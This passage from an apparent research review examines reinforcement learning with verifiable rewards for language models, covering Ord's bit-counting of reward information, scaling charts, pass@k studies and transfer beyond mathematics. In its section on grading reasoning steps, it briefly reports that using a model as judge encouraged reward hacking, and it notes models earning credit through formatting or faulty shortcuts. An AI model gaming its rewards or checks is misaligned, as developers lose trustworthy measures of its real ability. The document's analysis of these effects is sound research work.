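Tasks also lose most of their value once a model can reliably solve them. A question that a model solves 1% of the time becomes much more useful as the model improves, but it is nearly useless once the success rate reaches 99%. Developers can reuse a task more often than a text, because the model makes new attempts each time. Lambert says RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few tasks, while ordinary training on worked examples usually makes one or two. DeepSeek made only 1.6 passes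 over the questions it used to train R1-Zero.

The check has to be quick as well as correct, so a field can lag even when its results are checkable in principle. Automatic tests on realistic software projects can take a long time to run, and a single training step needs hundreds of results. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and Guo and colleagues report that R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3.

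Some checks are also more reliable than others. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case. Lean catches nearly all errors in a proof, but it doesn't check whether the problem was translated into Lean correctly, so a verified proof may solve a different problem from the one intended. DeepMind spent about 100,000 TPU-days translating problems from ordinary language into Lean, more than it spent on learning to prove them.

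## How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets any feedback, and that feedback may be only a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. In pre-training, the model gets the right answer for every token. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to quantify this difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He concluded that, on the long tasks developers now care about, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

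### Counting bits

A fair coin toss gives one bit of information. A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and if all of them were equally likely, identifying the right one would take about 16 bits. That is the most a new model can learn from a single token. A trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so it learns less from each token. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

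The Chinchilla formula gives almost the same answer. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 uses natural logarithms, and converting it to bits gives 2.85 per token.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. For early reasoning models such as o1, Ord assumes at least 10,000 tokens per rollout, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token in pre-training. Longer tasks provide even less information per token. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. Ord guesses that about 1 million of these were the model's own output. At that length, a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per million tokens, about 3 million times less than pre-training.

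The figure of 3 bits overstates what pre-training can teach, though, because it includes the part of language that nobody could predict. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, that part is 1.82 of the 1.974 nats, or 2.63 bits. A better model could have predicted only the remaining 0.22 bits or so. Using 0.22 instead of 3 cuts the two ratios by a factor of more than ten, to about 2,200 and 220,000, which are still very large.

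### When the result is no surprise

A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model nearly always fails, another failure tells it almost nothing. For a success rate p, the average information per rollout is the entropy of the outcome:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 0.1%, a success provides about 10 bits. But 999 of every 1,000 rollouts fail, and each failure provides only 0.0014 bits, so the average is 0.011 bits per rollout. The table combines this average with rollout length. Its last two columns show how many times more information per token pre-training provides, assuming pre-training provides 3 bits per token.

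| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Ratio for 10,000 tokens | Ratio for 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 64,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 | 370,000 | 37 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 2.6 million | 260 million |

The contrast between pre-training and reinforcement learning is greatest when a model guesses at random. Suppose the right answer is one token out of 100,000. In pre-training, the model is given the right token, which provides about 17 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, the reward nearly always shows only that the guess was wrong, which rules out one token and provides about 0.00001 bits.

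A weak model could also remain at a low success rate for a long time. If each tenfold rise in the success rate took the same amount of compute, a model improving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would use three quarters of its compute below 1%. Nobody has established that success rates rise this way in reinforcement learning, but the example shows why developers don't start reinforcement learning with an untrained model.

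The same problem returns when a model almost always succeeds, and Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty, as AlphaProof's scheduler did, keeps the information per rollout high but doesn't shorten the rollouts.

### What the count leaves out

Ord warns that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn far less in pre-training, in reinforcement learning or in both. The bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while much of the information in web text is about details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

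A reward that carries little information can still improve a model a lot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several finished training runs. Choosing one of eight adds at most three bits, but even one bit can be enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one. Similarly, a model may already know two ways to solve a kind of problem but usually use the worse one, and it needs very little information to switch.

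Training with pass-or-fail rewards raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero about fivefold while supplying less than a megabyte of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, calculates that the training used about 5.3 million rollouts and therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pre-training would supply as much with 1.8 million tokens, or about a dozen novels. Nobody would expect a dozen more novels to produce the same gain in a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

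If reinforcement learning adds so little information, a model should need very few parameters to store it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Its smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training only this add-on worked as well as training all the model's parameters. In supervised training, where a model imitates worked examples, small add-ons fell behind once the training set was too large for them.

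In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, adjusting only a handful of parameters. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the test problems.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Imitating worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
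| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Some of the 15-point gain on GSM8K may have come from learning how to present answers. In another set of experiments in the same paper, with a different training set-up, the model already solved 88.2% of the GSM8K problems before training, and training 13 numbers raised this to only 91.8%. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained and to 55.2% when every parameter could change, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed more trained numbers than Qwen models, and they mention the possibility that Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training.

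### Why a few bits might be enough

Defenders of reinforcement learning explain these results by arguing that a reward supplies few bits, but all of them concern the goal. Pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether it solves the problem. A worked solution contains the key idea, but also the author's phrasing, layout and variable names, and the model has to learn all of it because nothing marks the parts that matter. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on style. Over many attempts, whatever helps the model succeed goes with high rewards, while accidental features appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel out.

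Reinforcement learning often brings clear gains within tens of steps and very large ones within thousands, which would be remarkable in pre-training. But steps aren't a fair unit of comparison, because a single step of R1-Zero's training contained 512 rollouts. Ten steps therefore meant over 5,000 attempts and possibly tens of millions of tokens.

The explanation is still a conjecture. Morris and colleagues call their version a hypothesis, and their experiment can't settle the matter because the training text also differed between the two methods, with the model learning from its own attempts in reinforcement learning and from solutions written by somebody else in the other method. A second argument compares reinforcement learning with repeated rejection sampling. Both use the model's own text, and rejection sampling gives feedback on every token, yet defenders of the explanation report that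 rejection sampling works less well. That fits the explanation, but reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, which could account for some of the difference.

An even more speculative idea is that pre-training leaves a model above many narrow valleys of better performance. On this view, the pre-training signal is too noisy to move the model into any of them, but a precise reward can. This would explain why the gains come suddenly and in particular subjects, but nobody has tested it directly.

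Even if the explanation is right, an important part of Ord's argument still holds. A few well-chosen bits can teach a model only what it can already almost do, so they can't teach it a language from nothing. A skill that takes billions of bits to describe has to be learned from another source, which so far has been text.

### Mid-training

Developers increasingly prepare a model for reinforcement learning with an extra stage called mid-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text resembles the tasks that will follow. Before reinforcement learning on software tasks, for example, it might train on records of an agent opening files, running tests and correcting its mistakes. Ordinary web text contains few such records, because people who publish a program rarely include every step that led to it.

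Mid-training raises the success rate at the start of reinforcement learning. If it raises the rate from 0.1% to 10%, each rollout carries about 41 times as much information on average. Mid-training also teaches the model much of what the task requires, at several bits per token, which leaves less for the reward to teach.

This makes the two kinds of learning signal harder to separate. If reinforcement learning works well only after mid-training, developers who turn to checkable tasks because web text is running out still need text, but a rarer and more specialised kind. They can pay people to write it or have a stronger model produce it. Readers also have little way to judge how much the reward contributed to a mid-trained model's score unless the developer publishes the model's score from before reinforcement learning.

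### Reading OpenAI's charts

Counting bits doesn't show how much a model improves when a developer spends more on reinforcement learning. Ord examined this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for inference, which increases when the finished model spends longer on each answer. On both charts, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line along a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

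A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore adds about half as much accuracy, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

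The 10,000 is rounded. If accuracy rises 33 points with each hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, a rate at which 60 points would take about 7,400 times as much.

Ord then compares this with pre-training. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more pre-training, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next in the early years, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Under his rule, matching that gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

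Such poor returns didn't matter while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, so ten times as much would have raised the total by only about a third. But a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the two stages now used equal compute, in which case another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in late 2025 that reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute, whereas another millionfold increase would multiply the total by on the order of a million.

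He was less sure how much cheap growth remained. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 version, allows for one more tenfold increase at the other leading companies, while the November paper allows for a tenfold or hundredfold one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but objects that the evidence on returns is weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, Ord estimated slopes from a few points, and such slopes depend on details that outsiders don't have. The November paper includes a labelled copy of the chart, which resolves the first problem but not the other two. Nearly all the evidence still comes from one company's models.

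Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was cheap. Later methods may do much better. In controlled experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the line were twice as steep, 100 times more reinforcement learning would match 100 times more inference, which would remove the disadvantage. However, Epoch AI notes that those experiments were much smaller than the training runs for o1 and o3.

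Its other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. This weakens Ord's claim that longer reasoning will be a lasting burden on users, but it doesn't make another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning cheaper for the first developer to attempt it.

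### A shifted curve or a flatter one

Ord's two results describe different things, and the lack of information does not by itself explain the poor returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep, so the next tenfold increase in compute would help as much as before. The curve can be flatter only if the information per unit of compute falls as training goes on.

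Growing rollouts could cause such a fall. R1-Zero's rollouts lengthened steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to around 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, K, the total compute C grows with its square:

C ∝ K², so log K = ½ log C

A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps. If each tenfold increase in steps brings the same gain, the curve is half as steep as it would be if rollouts stayed the same length.

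That effect is large, but too small to explain Ord's comparison, in which reinforcement learning needs a millionfold increase in compute where pre-training needs a hundredfold one, or three times as many tenfold steps. A shortage of varied tasks could account for some of the remainder, because a model that keeps practising the same tasks gains less and less on a separate test. Developers can address both causes by limiting the length of rollouts and buying more tasks. While reinforcement learning was cheap, they could improve results by adding compute without doing either, so the slopes in OpenAI's charts may partly reflect what was convenient at the time.

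### Curves from controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments designed to measure these curves. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it regularly on 1,000 similar problems they had kept back. The share it solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model makes 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

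For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The prediction was accurate, so reinforcement learning can be about as predictable as pre-training, at least on problems like those in training. Training on a mixture of mathematics and code gave similarly regular curves.

The ceilings matter more to the question of a shortage. Their best method levelled off at 61%, and more compute with the same model and problems would have added almost nothing. Changes to the method could raise the ceiling, as could a larger model, larger batches or longer rollouts. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Raising the output limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. By Ord's count, the longer rollouts carry less information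 per token, but they were the better choice for a developer with enough compute.

Discarding tasks that the model always passed or always failed also improved the results, as expected from the entropy formula. Retiring problems once the model succeeded on at least 90% of its attempts at them helped too.

Later work has tested the curves outside the training subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some code. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but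 much less so for programming and planning.

These results can't show which curve would hold over a hundredfold increase. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that both curves fit well over a limited range, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. They also cite Meta's report that scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps. This is useful evidence from a large developer, but if rollouts grew longer during training, later steps used more compute, and the line would be less steep if plotted against compute.

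Some of the levelling off comes from how researchers keep score, since no model can solve more than 100% of a test. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* by giving game-playing programs Elo ratings, which are used in chess and have no upper limit. They trained small networks from scratch on two video games and compared each pair of networks on the same game levels. Every tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about four comparisons in five. The ratings predicted performance at up to 100 times more compute, while the games' own scores did not. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every environment has a scaling law like this, and neither game involved a language model.

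### Getting more from each rollout

If one bit per rollout is too little, a developer can try to make the feedback richer. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which grading the intermediate steps gives more signal than a single reward at the end but takes more compute.

Partial credit is the simplest option. A program run on ten tests can pass any number from zero to ten, and a result with eleven possible values carries up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Partial credit helps most when complete success is rare. It let ordinary GRPO make progress on the programming language Q in the experiment by Agashe and colleagues. But the trained model fully solved only 5% of the problems while passing 27% of the tests, because a model can get a lot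 of partial credit without fully solving any problem.

Another option is to grade each step of the reasoning. Marking 20 steps as correct or incorrect could provide up to 20 bits and show where an attempt went wrong. Guo and colleagues tried this while developing DeepSeek-R1 and decided the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct, and using a model as the judge encouraged reward hacking. Lean avoids some of these problems in mathematics because it can check every step of a proof. But a step can be valid without helping to finish the proof, so even a perfect check doesn't show whether the model is making progress.

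Written feedback can identify what went wrong as well as where. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) used written critiques of earlier failures to train a system that writes instructions for another model. Training settled in less than half as many steps as with numerical scores alone. The paper attributes this to the extra information in the critiques but does not measure that information. A person or system also has to write the critiques, and a mistaken one could send the training in the wrong direction.

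The most detailed feedback comes from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the weaker model writes a rollout, and the stronger model computes how likely it would have been to produce each token. The weaker model then learns to avoid tokens to which the stronger model gives a low probability. Every token provides feedback, as in pre-training, but the text is the weaker model's own attempt, including its mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab has reported that on-policy distillation was 50 to 100 times faster than reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end.

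That would cancel much of Ord's ratio for short rollouts. But the developer of the strongest model can use the method only to make smaller, cheaper versions of that model, as with synthetic text from a stronger model.

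## Whether the gains reach beyond the starting model and the trained field

The developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from, so it depends heavily on practice with checkable tasks. If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, pre-training sets a limit on what practice can achieve. And if the gains stay in mathematics and code, practice there will do little for other fields.

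### What the model could do before

A model that solves a problem after RLVR may have been able to solve it before, on a lucky attempt. Researchers check this with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

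Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. After training, it always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three, so both scores are 70%. The model is now far more useful to someone who asks only once, but it can no longer solve three problems that it could solve before with repeated attempts.

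*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with the same models before that training (the starting models). In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

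In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

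By the end of training, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the new problems than it could at the start. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. Most of the loss came over the next 300 steps, when pass@1 rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models couldn't. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model hadn't solved.

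Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model produce good solutions more often but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, however, extended what a model could solve at every number of attempts they tested.

If they are right, checkable tasks can't fully replace human text, because a developer would still need better pre-training to raise the limit. But the trained model is still far below that limit. It solved only 28% of the new problems on a single attempt, while the starting model solved 69% within 256 attempts. Closing that gap would be valuable in itself, because a user without a verifier can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

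### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A high pass@k may therefore be weak evidence of a model's reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain the correct answers. They removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The starting model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is harder because a program has to pass every test.

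In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of it trained by RLVR. The starting model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead under the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts.

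They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. In a large group of attempts, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36, so the model moves towards sound reasoning even though nothing checks its steps. If the model has learned a faulty shortcut that usually gives the right answer, the same training will strengthen the shortcut.

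Neither side's evidence on the reasoning is decisive. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a handful of problems. Wen and colleagues evaluated far more solutions, but relied on a model with 8 billion parameters to judge them. They had the model judge each solution several times and checked some of its judgments by hand. They also required reasoning to be complete, so a starting model that skipped steps could lose credit for a sound solution.

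Even sound written reasoning does not show how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed its probability of giving the same answer. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzles and other short tasks, its answers depended less on the written reasoning in 19 of them. On tasks where the reasoning hardly mattered, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. AIME problems are probably harder to solve without written steps, so this finding may not apply to the comparison by Wen and colleagues.

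### New solutions hidden by lost ones

A fall in pass@256 shows that a model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such gains in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems. During training, they retested problems that the starting model had failed on all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but became unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

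They attribute the losses to RLVR training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds on one of eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, so it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of methods the model uses, which hurts it on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the losses in problems that the starting model rarely answers correctly. Training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it produces a correct answer.

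Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed. GRPO provides no training signal in that case, so they gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult tests.

Their final method gives the most weight to these unsolved problems and none to those the model solves on at least half of its attempts. It also gives correct attempts less weight than ordinary RLVR does. The table compares the method with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm.

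| Test | Pass@1, starting model | Pass@1, selective training | Pass@256, starting model | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The narrowing is therefore largely avoidable. Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence that the model can go beyond its starting point, because selective training left pass@256 almost unchanged on three of the four tests. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. It is also hard to show that a model lacked an ability to begin with, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

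### Building new methods from familiar steps

The experiments by Yue and colleagues ran for at most a few hundred steps, so longer training might have produced something new. The best-known test of this is ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), prolonged training let a model solve more puzzles about letters arranged in two dimensions, which the starting model had done badly on. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

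Researchers rarely know whether a method was missing from an ordinary language model's pre-training data or merely rare. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pre-training a model only on a small invented language of symbols. Its rules let the model replace certain strings with single letters, such as "dff" with "b". In pre-training, the model saw only single replacements, one after another. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter, and the reward depended only on the last letter and the format.

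The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens, which made the harder problems impossible to finish one replacement at a time. They tested 16 problems at each of five levels of difficulty. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved ten problems at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve even the hardest problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easiest levels.

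It did this by combining replacements. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" straight into "a". The model rarely used these shortcuts at first, but after about 12,500 training steps it used them more often than single replacements, and it built up a set that it reused.

Rejection sampling improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It trains on every successful attempt in full, including any invalid shortcuts that did not spoil the result. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages shortcuts that appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

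This is good evidence that RLVR can create a method that a model practically never used before. But the model had already learned every replacement that the shortcuts combine, and the length limit partly explains why the starting model failed. With a higher limit, it might have solved some problems step by step. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the shortcuts emerged only when the model had learned during pre-training to chain replacements usefully.

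They repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports a similar result on a family of invented problems, where reinforcement learning in stages raised the success rate to 100%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets 80% of steps right will complete a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises its accuracy to 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. On pass@1,024, this would look like a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable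 at steps it already knew. For long tasks, this distinction matters less in practice, because the user gets a solution that was previously out of reach.

The multiplication doesn't help with a step the model can't perform at all. For example, the model that Agashe and colleagues trained on the programming language Q still solved very few problems after ordinary GRPO and did much better only with worked examples.

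### Better presentation and random rewards

Some of the improvement in short training runs has little to do with reasoning. A verifier usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box or between two markers, and marks a correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere. A model can therefore raise its score by learning where to put the answer.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before RLVR, the model gave a correct answer in the required format on 5.0% of problems. A short run of RLVR raised this to 17.5%, but the model's accuracy ignoring format changed much less.

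They then identified patterns in the network's internal activity that RLVR had strengthened, most of them related to layout, arithmetic symbols and the start of new steps. When they strengthened the same patterns in the starting model without training it, the score rose to 19.2%. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy measured without regard to format did improve, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model eventually learned more than presentation.

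In a related experiment, Du and colleagues found 29 school mathematics problems that a starting model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token but solved after RLVR. With random sampling, the starting model solved each one within 64 attempts. This supports Yue and colleagues, although the problems were fairly easy and the starting model solved them on 23.5% of its attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise reports that RLVR changed what a model wrote without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

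Du and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which some models improved even with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correct answers and can be random. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the models any. Du and colleagues cite the explanation that training draws out habits from pre-training. Chen and colleagues suggest that short training may also partly teach a model to follow the expected format. When they accepted a correct answer in any box, the starting model's scores rose on every test.

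A gain under RLVR therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the verifier. Researchers need a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably a second family of models, because models may respond differently. Agashe and colleagues included a Llama model partly to guard against peculiarities of Qwen. Yue, Wen, Chen, Du and their respective colleagues all relied mainly or entirely on Qwen models, so their results could reflect those peculiarities. This concern applies less to Abdulsalam and colleagues' work with an invented language, because they controlled everything the model had seen.

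### Ord's prediction of depth without breadth

Even a real new skill may be useful only in the field where the model learned it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay where he counted bits, Ord predicts that reinforcement learning will make models very good at the tasks developers choose but bring fewer improvements elsewhere.

Ord's main precedent is game-playing programs. DeepMind's early agents reached superhuman levels at some Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. A program that could beat anyone at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training works differently because web text covers thousands of subjects that the developer never had in mind. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 could do things that surprised its makers, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning.

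He presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, a higher score on a mathematics test will be weaker evidence of a model's general ability than it used to be, because the developer may have trained specifically for mathematics.

A weakness of the comparison with games is that the Atari and Go programs started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model has already learned concepts that many fields share. Also, the amount of information in a reward limits how much a model can learn from it, but not how widely the model can apply what it learns. For example, learning to check an answer before giving it might take very few bits, yet help with a contract as much as with an equation.

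### What carries over

Gains carry over to similar problems. After Yue and colleagues trained the Qwen model on competition problems, its first-attempt score on MATH-500, a separate set of mathematics problems, rose from 34.5% to 76.3%. Its score rose less on new problems from its own training collection. Some of the MATH-500 gain may come from better formatting, since the starting model often formatted its answers badly and already solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts.

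The circuit-simplifying model learned shortcuts that also worked with new variables and on a type of pattern its training had never required. This is more impressive than solving another problem of the same kind, but it is still transfer within one task.

Transfer to physics is less certain. Wen and colleagues saw no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics problems. They suggest that their training was too narrow, because it used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva answers often take other forms. Chen and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, but with a more varied collection of problems, and their selective method raised first-attempt accuracy on Minerva from 24.4% to 37.1%. Their result shows that training on mathematics alone can raise a score on problems that go beyond mathematics. But the two groups used different starting models and scoring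 methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that variety explains the different results.

DeepSeek's intermediate models allow a rough comparison on everyday requests. Their AlpacaEval scores rose far less after RLVR on checkable tasks than after the last stage, which also rewarded good answers to everyday requests. Some skill may have carried over from checkable tasks, but training for everyday requests was far more effective. Part of either gain could be style, because the score depends on a judge's preferences.

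These experiments did not test writing, law or medicine, the fields where Ord's prediction would matter most. They also don't settle how model size affects the gains. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR research uses models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. DeepSeek's team found that RLVR without worked examples did not perform well on a 32-billion-parameter model, although it had succeeded on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Another team later got strong results with 32 billion parameters using a different training recipe, so size was not the only obstacle.

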